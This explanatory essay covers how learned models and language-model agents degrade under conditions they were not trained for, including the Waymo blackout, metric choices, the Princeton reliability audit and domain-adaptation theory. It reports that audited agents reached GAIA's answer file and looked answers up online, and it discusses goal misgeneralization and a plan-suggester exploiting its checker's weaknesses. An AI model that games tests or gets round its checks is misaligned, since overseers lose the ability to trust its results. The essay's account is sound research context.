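# Graceful degradation of learned models in situations they were not trained for: what scale and reinforcement learning do and do not guarantee

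## What graceful degradation means and why it is expected

A system degrades gracefully if it keeps working, at a reduced level, as conditions worsen. For a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, this means both that performance falls gradually as conditions depart from those of training and that the failures that occur do limited harm. The opposite is brittle failure, in which a small further change in conditions makes performance collapse or makes one failure very harmful. Larger models and longer training have improved learned systems on most of what their developers measure. Better performance does not by itself imply milder failures, but it makes them natural to expect, and there are other reasons to expect them.

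For example, on 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then takes a turn, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But the cars also occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. With so many signals dark at once, the requests piled up, replies came late, and waiting cars added to the jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that stalled Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

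The cars had encountered single dark signals before, but the confirmation procedure dated from Waymo's early deployment and had handled only smaller outages. A flood of requests from a much larger fleet was an unmodelled situation, or gap, meaning one with a relevant feature that the training data, the simulator or the model's learned representation of the world did not cover. The omission here was at least partly in the service around the cars, so a model and the system that contains it can degrade differently. A degradation curve plots performance against how severely conditions depart from those in training. For this service, the curve would presumably stay almost level through the small outages and then drop.

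### Training, shift, scale and reward

The training distribution is the range of situations in a model's training data, together with how often each occurs. If a self-driving car's training data come mostly from dry streets in daylight, snow at night makes up little or none of the distribution. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the training distribution and the distribution of situations in which the model is used, written P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_deploy(X, Y), where X is the inputs and Y the correct outputs. Classical statistical learning assumes that the two distributions are equal, so a good test score on data like the training data is not enough to predict how the model will perform on different data.

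Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of data and the compute used in training. Reinforcement learning, or RL, is training in which a model acts, receives a reward and undergoes adjustment to earn more of it. The model's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the usual target is the expected value of the discounted sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

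where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Developers usually train language models with RL only after the models have learned to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes answers or carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code interpreter. A scorer rates the results, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a second model fitted to human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A fine-tuned model therefore has two sets of training conditions, the original text and the RL tasks, and a situation can appear in one but not the other.

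### What can change

"Out of distribution" is a very coarse label, since it leaves open which part of the situation is new. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into its parts. The world is in a state s, the model receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows:

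p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor on the right can change while the others stay the same. For a car, dirt on a camera changes what the model observes without changing the street. Ice changes how the car responds to the same pressure on the brake. A closed lane removes an available action (an earlier scheme by Haider and colleagues lists actions as a separate element). An official request to keep the roads clear for ambulances changes what counts as success, so a trip that would have been a good result before the request is now a bad one. An office assistant built on a language model can face all four kinds of change: a new file format, a program that behaves differently after an update, a revoked permission, or a client who now wants brevity instead of thoroughness.

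The factor p(s) covers new starting conditions. The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), covers changes to the model or the hardware it runs on, such as pruning (removing connections) or lower numerical precision.

Objects in a model's environment can move without causing a shift. Obstacles that advance one cell per step constantly produce new observations, but they still follow the rule the model trained on. If they start moving two cells per step, the rule has changed, and that is a shift. A shift can also be undetectable from the agent's initial observations. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its side correctly. If it instead starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored, it still observes "left" 70% of the time, even though every observation is now wrong. The error can show only when the agent moves.

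The sorting matters because robustness to one change is weak evidence of robustness to another. In small grid-world experiments with three standard RL algorithms, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, and none did best in every case. A claim that a model "handles distribution shift" should therefore specify which shift.

### How far, how abruptly, how harmfully

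"Graceful" can refer to three properties that don't always occur together: how little accuracy a model loses on average, how gradually it loses it, and how early an operator can notice. Suppose two models are tested under five increasing levels of fog. The first scores 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, and the second scores 90, 90, 90, 70 and 10%. Both average 70%, but the second drops 60 points at the last level alone. An operator would see the first model's accuracy fall from the second level onward, but would see no change in the second model until the fourth.

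Neither row of numbers measures harm. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, discussed MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating bacterial infections and matched experts in the field when used as intended. Given a bacterium discovered after the program was completed, MYCIN output "unrecognized response", which is useless but safe. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of the disease long before that. A count of right and wrong answers would record each case as one error. McCarthy added that the physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so the harm from a failure also depends on who reviews the output before acting on it.

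### Where the idea came from

Engineers first used the term for machines with broken parts. SAPO, a computer that Antonín Svoboda built in Czechoslovakia in 1951, used threefold redundancy with voting, so two working units could outvote a faulty one. A gracefully degrading design offers reduced service when full service is impossible, as when a building on emergency power runs its lifts slowly. In both cases the designer knows in advance what the parts are and what it means for one to fail.

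Expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, had a different weakness. Every part could be working and the problem could still fall outside the rules. McCarthy called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually did not recognise their own limits. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, proposed to fix this with a very large base of everyday knowledge. They observed that when specific expertise fails, people draw on increasingly general knowledge, which is less powerful but applies more widely. This is a good description of graceful degradation in a reasoner, since the answers get worse without becoming absurd.

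In the same decade, researchers in parallel distributed processing, an approach that models thought as the joint activity of many simple connected units, claimed that neural networks degrade gracefully by nature. An introductory chapter, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, states that the more the units or connections are disrupted, the more performance declines. This is because such a network stores no fact in one place. If a thousand units each supply a thousandth of the evidence that a red light means stop, removing a hundred of them weakens the evidence by a tenth, but the remaining evidence still supports the right answer.

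This result does not show that a network will also degrade gracefully in new situations. When units are damaged, the question and its correct answer stay the same, and the surviving units still hold the information needed. In a situation that training did not cover, that information may be missing from every unit. All thousand then respond according to what they learned about something else, and redundancy only makes the wrong answer more stable. *Parallel Distributed Processing* also notes that a network responds to a new input according to its similarity to the training inputs. This works well when the inputs are similar in ways that matter for the correct answer, and badly otherwise. In the factorisation above, damage changes the machinery behind p(a | s, o), while a new situation usually changes one of the other factors.

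### Extending capacity at the boundary

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018), by the safety researcher David Woods, draws on studies of hospitals, spaceflight and other organisations under pressure. It argues that every system can handle only a limited range of events, because its resources are finite and its surroundings vary. Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push the system beyond that range. Woods calls the opposite graceful extensibility, which is the ability to extend the range when events reach its edge by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. His main example is an emergency department that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event.

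On this account, the thing to watch for is saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post, interprets the San Francisco outage this way. It infers that people answered the confirmation requests, and points out that a company cannot add human operators at short notice as it can add computing power. The procedure that saturated was itself a safety measure. As Fortune (2025) noted, designers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when unsure, which is prudent for one car but can block a street when many cars do it.

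Woods's idea of extensibility is more demanding than graceful degradation because it concerns what a system can add to its existing capacity, not just how that capacity runs down. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training can add only what it works out while answering or what people and other systems supply. Woods also warns that the limits of a system's capacity are uncertain and that those responsible tend to be overconfident about where they lie, partly because staff quietly fill the gaps and so hide how close the system is to those limits.

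### Reasons for expecting scale and RL to help

The simplest argument for expecting graceful degradation is that more data and more varied simulation put more situations inside the training distribution. This surely means the model meets unfamiliar situations less often. But situations are combinations of features, and thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion combinations. Waymo's cars, for example, had a rule for individual dark traffic signals, but several dark signals together can be a different situation. Wider coverage also doesn't determine whether performance declines gradually or collapses in the situations that training still leaves out.

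RL lets a model practise recovering from its own errors, which more examples of good conduct do not. A model that only imitates skilled drivers sees only the positions that skilled drivers get into. After a small slip, it is in a position the examples don't cover, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound although nothing in the world has changed. Under RL, the model trains on its own slips and is rewarded for recovering from them. But this practice may be limited in range, because a simulator produces only the mishaps it can represent and the reward favours only the recoveries it registers. If every practice run ends in a reset, a mistake that would be irreversible outside the simulator may carry only a small penalty.

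Another hope is that scale and RL together produce more general reasoning, so that a model in a strange situation can work out what to do from principles. Lenat and colleagues hoped for the same from their knowledge base. If it works, this is the strongest of the arguments, because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the situation. It also carries the most serious risk. A model uses its reasoning ability to pursue whatever aim it has acquired, and in goal misgeneralization a model in a new situation stays competent but pursues an aim other than the intended one. Garrabrant (2018) argues in *Robustness to Scale* that a system may behave well only because it is too weak to find the disastrous ways of accomplishing its task, or the way around its restrictions. For such a system, the added capability is the change in conditions that causes the failure.

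### Gaps met by chance and gaps found by search

All three arguments rely on the unstated assumption that situations arise without regard to the model's weaknesses. If p(x) is the probability of situation x and h(x) is the harm the model does in it, the expected harm is the sum of p(x) · h(x) over all situations, so rare gaps contribute little unless they are very harmful. But someone who deliberately searches for weaknesses will look for the situation with the largest h(x) they can find, regardless of p(x).

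If a car mishandles one junction in a million, the probability of at least one failure over 7,000 independent crossings is about 0.7%. But a person who discovers which feature triggers the failure, and can reproduce it with, say, a sticker on a sign, can cause it at every crossing. Even without an attacker, the crossings may not be independent, since a power cut presents every car in the city with the same unfamiliar situation on the same afternoon.

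The searcher can also be a component of the system itself. Garrabrant describes a system in which one component suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester grows stronger relative to the checker, it may come up with plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The search for gaps is then part of normal operation, and scaling up only the suggester makes that search more effective.

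## Measuring how performance falls as conditions change

To find out whether a model degrades gracefully, testers must deliberately worsen its conditions and record the results. They choose a kind of change, put it on a severity scale, run the same tasks several times at each of several severities, and plot the degradation curve. They report the absolute drop, the retention (accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy) and the worst harm separately. Most of these steps involve a choice that can make the same model look graceful or brittle.

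### Drawing the curve

A tester has to choose the kind of change first, because a model's performance in fog is weak evidence about its performance on ice. For an agent, meaning a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, the main choice is which input to disturb. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared agents on the same tasks with and without disturbances, using four places in the interaction and three types of corruption. The results depended more on where the disturbance entered than on its type, and the most damaging place differed with the task environment. A tester who garbles only the user's instructions could therefore miss a serious weakness to garbled tool results.

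A severity scale needs only to put conditions in order, but its spacing affects the shape of the curve. Suppose a driving model's accuracy falls from 90% to 30% as visibility shrinks from 100 metres to 50. The curve shows a sudden drop if the scale has one step between those two points, but a gradual slope if it has ten. It's therefore better to use a scale with a meaning outside the test, such as metres of visibility or the percentage of tool calls that fail, so that "a small further change" refers to something an operator could encounter.

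The tasks have to stay the same at every severity, since otherwise harder tasks could cause a drop that looks like the effect of harder conditions. Repeated runs help to distinguish a real drop from chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a single run of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points between neighbouring severities may be due to chance.

Repeating each task also shows how consistently an agent succeeds. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task and injected errors into their tools. The share of tasks that an agent passed at least once stayed fairly stable, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. Independent attempts would produce this pattern. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in three is 1 − (1 − p)³ and the chance of three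 passes is p³. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of at least one pass falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while the chance of three passes falls from 73% to 51%.

Retention, the share of its original accuracy that a model keeps, can give a different impression from the absolute drop. A model that falls from 90% to 72% accuracy and one that falls from 30% to 24% both have a retention of 80%, but the first has lost 18 points and the second 6. Retention can also hide a total loss of ability. On a test with four options per question, a model that falls from 50% to 25% keeps half its accuracy but does no better than guessing.

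Increased computation can also be a sign of degradation. In *AgentPerturb*, runs that succeeded despite a disturbance sometimes used substantially more computation, so an operator might see computation rise while accuracy still looks normal.

Harm needs to be recorded separately from task performance, and the worst harm seen in a test is only a lower bound on the worst harm possible. If severe failures occur in 1% of runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers can also overlook harm that occurred. Ye and colleagues checked for safety violations using transcripts of the agents' actions, server logs and snapshots of the final state. A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the violations that their full method found. Their scoring rule also multiplies the task score by a safety factor that falls to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action,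 so good work on the rest of the task can't make up for it.

### How a smooth average can hide abrupt failures

Suppose a test contains 100 types of task, and the model does each type perfectly up to a threshold severity and fails it completely beyond it. If the thresholds are spread evenly between severities 0 and 10, average accuracy falls in a straight line, from 90% at severity 1 to 50% at severity 5 and 10% at severity 9. If all 100 thresholds are at 5, average accuracy stays at 100% until severity 5 and then drops to zero. In both cases, the model fails just as abruptly on each type of task.

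More generally, if F(s) is the share of task types with a threshold at or below severity s, average accuracy is

A(s) = 1 − F(s)

The slope of this curve depends entirely on how the thresholds are distributed. It contains no information about how suddenly any one task fails.

Whether the smooth average is reassuring depends on how many task types a user needs. A company that uses the model evenly across all 100 types will see accuracy slipping and have time to respond. A customer who needs only one type will get no such warning, because the model performs that task perfectly until conditions reach the threshold and then fails completely.

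Per-task results from repeated runs can show the difference. At severity 5, a model with evenly spread thresholds always passes half the task types and always fails the rest, while a model that has weakened a little on everything might pass each type in about half its runs. Both average 50%, so testers should plot a curve for each task type beside the average.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate a fall

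Scoring only complete successes can also make a moderate decline look severe. Suppose a task has ten parts, and worsening conditions lower the success rate on each part from 95% to 80%. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, to 0.80¹⁰, about 11%. With partial credit, the average score falls from 9.5 correct parts to 8. The model therefore keeps 84% of its original score with partial credit, but only 18% when all ten parts must be right.

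The result depends on the parts failing independently. If the ten parts always succeed or fail together, the whole-task score falls only from 95% to 80%. Most real tasks presumably lie between these extremes, and the average success rate per part isn't enough to determine where.

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with performance close to random until a certain scale and well above it afterwards. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the scoring usually creates the jump. If p is the probability that a model gets one token (a short unit of text, here a digit) right, and an answer has L tokens, then

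accuracy ≈ pᴸ

If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. When L is large, a smooth rise in p can therefore look like a sudden rise in accuracy. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" acknowledges that tokens aren't really independent, but the formula matched the general pattern of the jumps in accuracy reported in earlier work.

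"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the choice of metric affects apparent jumps in ability, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family of models. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong made ability appear suddenly in the larger models. Scoring the same outputs by how many digits needed correction showed smooth improvement. More test questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the right option highest.

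This doesn't explain every case. The 2022 paper had already checked three text-generation tasks and found a jump under every available metric, including those that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only once the model's training error fell below a certain level.

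*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The results formed separate clusters even under a continuous score. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below Schaeffer and colleagues' cut-off for a jump, despite the rise from 20% to 90%.

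The evidence suggests that scoring produces many but not all of the reported jumps. The dispute is about improvement with scale, but the same problem arises when performance falls as conditions get more severe. A tester who sees a sudden drop under all-or-nothing scoring should rescore the same outputs with partial credit. If the sudden drop disappears, underlying performance was declining gradually.

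The all-or-nothing score is still valid. A bank transfer with nine correct fields and one wrong digit in the account number still fails, and someone who needs all ten parts to be correct needs to know about the fall from 60% to 11%. Partial credit is more useful for predicting how performance will change at a slightly higher severity.

### Robustness at one severity and the next

Many tests include only one degraded condition, so readers must guess how a model performs at other levels of degradation. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, examined how wrong such guesses can be. They added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten steps, each raising the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. They trained many models on clean images and images with the mildest noise, using both ordinary training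 and more than 20 methods intended to improve performance in new conditions. They then selected the models that did best at step 4 and measured their performance at steps 5 and 6.

The table gives some of their results as percentage accuracy. The small network has about 0.37 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million. VREx is a training method that penalises differences in error between training conditions.

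| Network and training method | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Small network, VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 is almost perfect at step 4 but gets nearly half the images wrong at step 6. The larger network does better than the small one with ordinary training and much worse with VREx, so size alone doesn't determine how well a network copes with noise. Li and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image two of the models relied on. The model from ordinary training used small local details, which noise easily destroys, while a more robust model used the overall shape of the digit. Local details work well until the noise is too strong, which would explain why good results at step 4 were a poor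 guide to results at step 6.

Robustness to severe conditions doesn't guarantee robustness to mild ones either. Training on digits with strong noise helped with weaker noise. But training on clean photographs together with their darkest versions lowered accuracy on mildly darkened photographs and even on the clean ones. Training on strongly rotated digits could also harm performance on slightly rotated ones.

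Li and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to noise in CLIP, a model pre-trained on a very large set of captioned images. They kept CLIP's learned features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. It matched networks trained from scratch on clean digits, but with one network design it trailed them by more than 40% at the mildest noise level. The researchers suspect that this kind of noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. When the digits were rotated, CLIP did slightly worse than the other networks at mild to moderate angles and much better at large ones.

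These are image experiments, many of them on simple digits, so the size of the drops may not carry over to other systems. But they show that a tester can't safely infer a whole performance curve from one or two points. The severities tested should be close together, especially near the conditions expected in use, and should extend beyond those conditions.

### The Princeton audit of agent reliability

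At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) carried out a much broader audit of language-model agents, reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They derived four dimensions of reliability from how fields such as aviation and nuclear power assess safety-critical systems, with twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

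In the table, p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a given task, Acc₀ is accuracy under normal conditions, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference) between the action frequencies of two runs |
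| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − mean normalised edit distance between the action sequences of two runs |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−mean of σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | min(accuracy with faults / Acc₀, 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | min(accuracy with changed formats / Acc₀, 1) |
| Robustness | Rephrasing | min(accuracy with reworded instructions / Acc₀, 1) |
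| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − mean gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of tasks with similar confidence, weighted by size |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − mean severity over tasks with a violation, where low = 0.25, medium = 0.5 and high = 1 |

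The robustness metrics measure retention, capped at 1. Outcome consistency measures how much runs agree, whether the agent succeeds or fails. With five runs, all passes or all failures give a score of 1, four passes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An earlier draft of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. The corrected formula can still overstate consistency with so few runs. A task that truly succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average, because five attempts often split unevenly by chance.

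Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of this average because rare, severe harm would disappear in it. They calculated safety separately:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

Even this figure can hide the worst case. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with low severity, gets the same score of 0.99 as an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with high severity.

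#### How the tests worked

The audit used two sets of tasks, GAIA and tau-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the tau-bench tasks, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The testers turned off random word sampling where the model allowed it. For the rephrasing test, another language model wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. The environment test renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times. The fault test injected problems such as timeouts and server errors with probability 0.2 per call. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from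 0 to 100, and a language-model judge checked for safety violations.

The team also had to stop agents from finding GAIA's answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, agents could reach a file containing the answers and had also looked them up on public websites. The final results come from a version that blocks access to both.

#### What the audit found

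Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

The contrast comes partly from how the reliability score works. Its robustness component has little room to rise because it is already high for weak agents. Between the least and most reliable agents, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, but predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, which accounts for more than three quarters of the gap. Some aspects of reliability have therefore improved.

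Most models scored near the maximum, between about 0.8 and 1.0, on robustness to both tool faults and changes in the environment. The least accurate agent in the audit had a perfect score for tool faults, but this means only that faults didn't lower its accuracy below 16.7%.

The fault test also seems milder than a rate of 0.2 suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software around each tool retries up to three times after a fault, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. If the experiments followed this code, only about 2% of calls would return a failure to the agent, and roughly two thirds of 20-call runs would return none. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with frequent faults.

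Rephrasing hurt performance more, with retention between 0.76 and 0.96. Most of the strongest models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench allows only a few sensible actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, perhaps because developers now train for it. Discrimination, how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on tau-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which answers to check. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54,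 where guessing would give 0.5.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. Agents also tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. The least accurate agent had higher outcome consistency than ten of the other fourteen, presumably because it reliably fails.

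Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with 80% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. If an agent always fails the same fifth of its tasks, an operator can give those tasks to someone else, but if it fails a different fifth each time, the operator has to check everything. A perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from that limit.

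The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common problem on tau-bench was an incorrect charge or refund.

#### Limits of the audit

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They also relied on a language model to judge safety, and their choice and weighting of metrics were partly subjective. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Tau-bench had only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score. The study also excluded deliberate attacks, so its results concern gaps that agents meet by chance.

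The audit's main limitation for judging graceful degradation is that it measured each kind of change at a single severity, which gives only one point on each curve. The image experiments show how quickly performance can fall just beyond such a point. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) goes further by treating reliability as a surface, R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repeats, ε the size of the change to the task and λ the rate of tool faults. Changes to the tasks alone lowered reliability by 8.8%, but the benchmark's 1,280 runs cover only two models.

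## What can be proved before any test

Tests cover only the conditions that a tester can create. A guarantee about any other conditions has to come from mathematics, and good performance in training isn't enough to supply one. Suppose a driving model does well on training data that contain no snow. A second model could give the same outputs except in snow, where its outputs are arbitrary. The two would have identical scores on the training data and on any test from the same source, so those scores alone can't prove anything about how either model behaves in snow.

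Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. It is the usual reason for trusting a test score, but *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that it fails under distribution shift.

### Equally good models that fail differently

The second snow model is artificial, and ordinary training might never produce one like it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined the models that ordinary training does produce. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

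The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast based on the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But in the standard epidemic equations, about 3% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. When they fitted the model to simulated early data, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the starting value of D.

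They then trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on far more images, but these copies all started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives the copies' average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four corruptions are at their highest intensity, and ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

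| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones, and a copy's accuracy on clean images was little help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones. Most of the drop in accuracy from 76% to 20% was common to all the copies, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not the drop. The larger network did better on every test, but its copies still varied much more on most of the altered images than on clean ones.

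A similar problem appeared in a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions with different random seeds and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a hospital that checked only the familiar cameras couldn't have told which version it had.

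Training larger models may narrow some of these differences. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike, while those of the smallest did not. But on rare tokens the models' predictions ended up further apart than before training, when they were all close to uniform. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Models that agree can also share a mistake.

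### A bound on error in new conditions

To prove anything about new conditions, one has to assume something about how they relate to the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for models that give yes-or-no answers. Let S be the source, meaning the training conditions, and T the target, meaning the new conditions. Let H be the set of models that training could in principle return. Then every model h in H satisfies

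ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in the target and ε_S(h) is its rate in the source. The divergence term, ½d(S, T), is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The best joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve.

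To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the source plus ½d(S, T). In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

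With a source error of 2%, a divergence term of 5% and a best joint error of 1%, the target error is at most 8%. But suppose the target consists entirely of snow, the source contains none, and H includes two models that always disagree on snow and agree on everything else. The divergence term is then 100%, and the bound is useless. The divergence term thus measures how much models can differ in the target because of underspecification.

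Scale directly reduces only the source error. Longer training, or more data of the same kind, lowers that error but doesn't change how much snowy streets differ from dry ones. Adding parameters enlarges H, which can lower but not raise the best joint error, because there are more models to choose from. It can also raise the divergence, but not lower it, because there are more pairs of models that might disagree. New data can lower the divergence if they resemble the target, so what the data cover matters as well as how much there is.

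The best joint error, λ, also matters when the definition of success changes. Suppose the inputs stay the same but the right answer reverses for 40% of them. The divergence is zero, but every model must be wrong about each of those inputs either before or after the change, so λ is at least 40% however large the model is.

The bound is hard to use in advance. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a divergence from unlabelled inputs, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. This requires a sample from the target, which isn't available for an unforeseen situation. Calculating the best joint error also requires correct answers from the target. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error, which can be very large if H is very flexible. A high bound means only that these assumptions don't rule out failure, so the model may still do well.

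### How small errors add up for an agent

An agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, so its errors can build up. The simulation lemma bounds the effect of this build-up when someone uses an imperfect model of the world, such as a simulator, to predict how well a policy will do. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A policy's value V(s) is its expected sum of rewards starting from state s, discounted by γ per step. This value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

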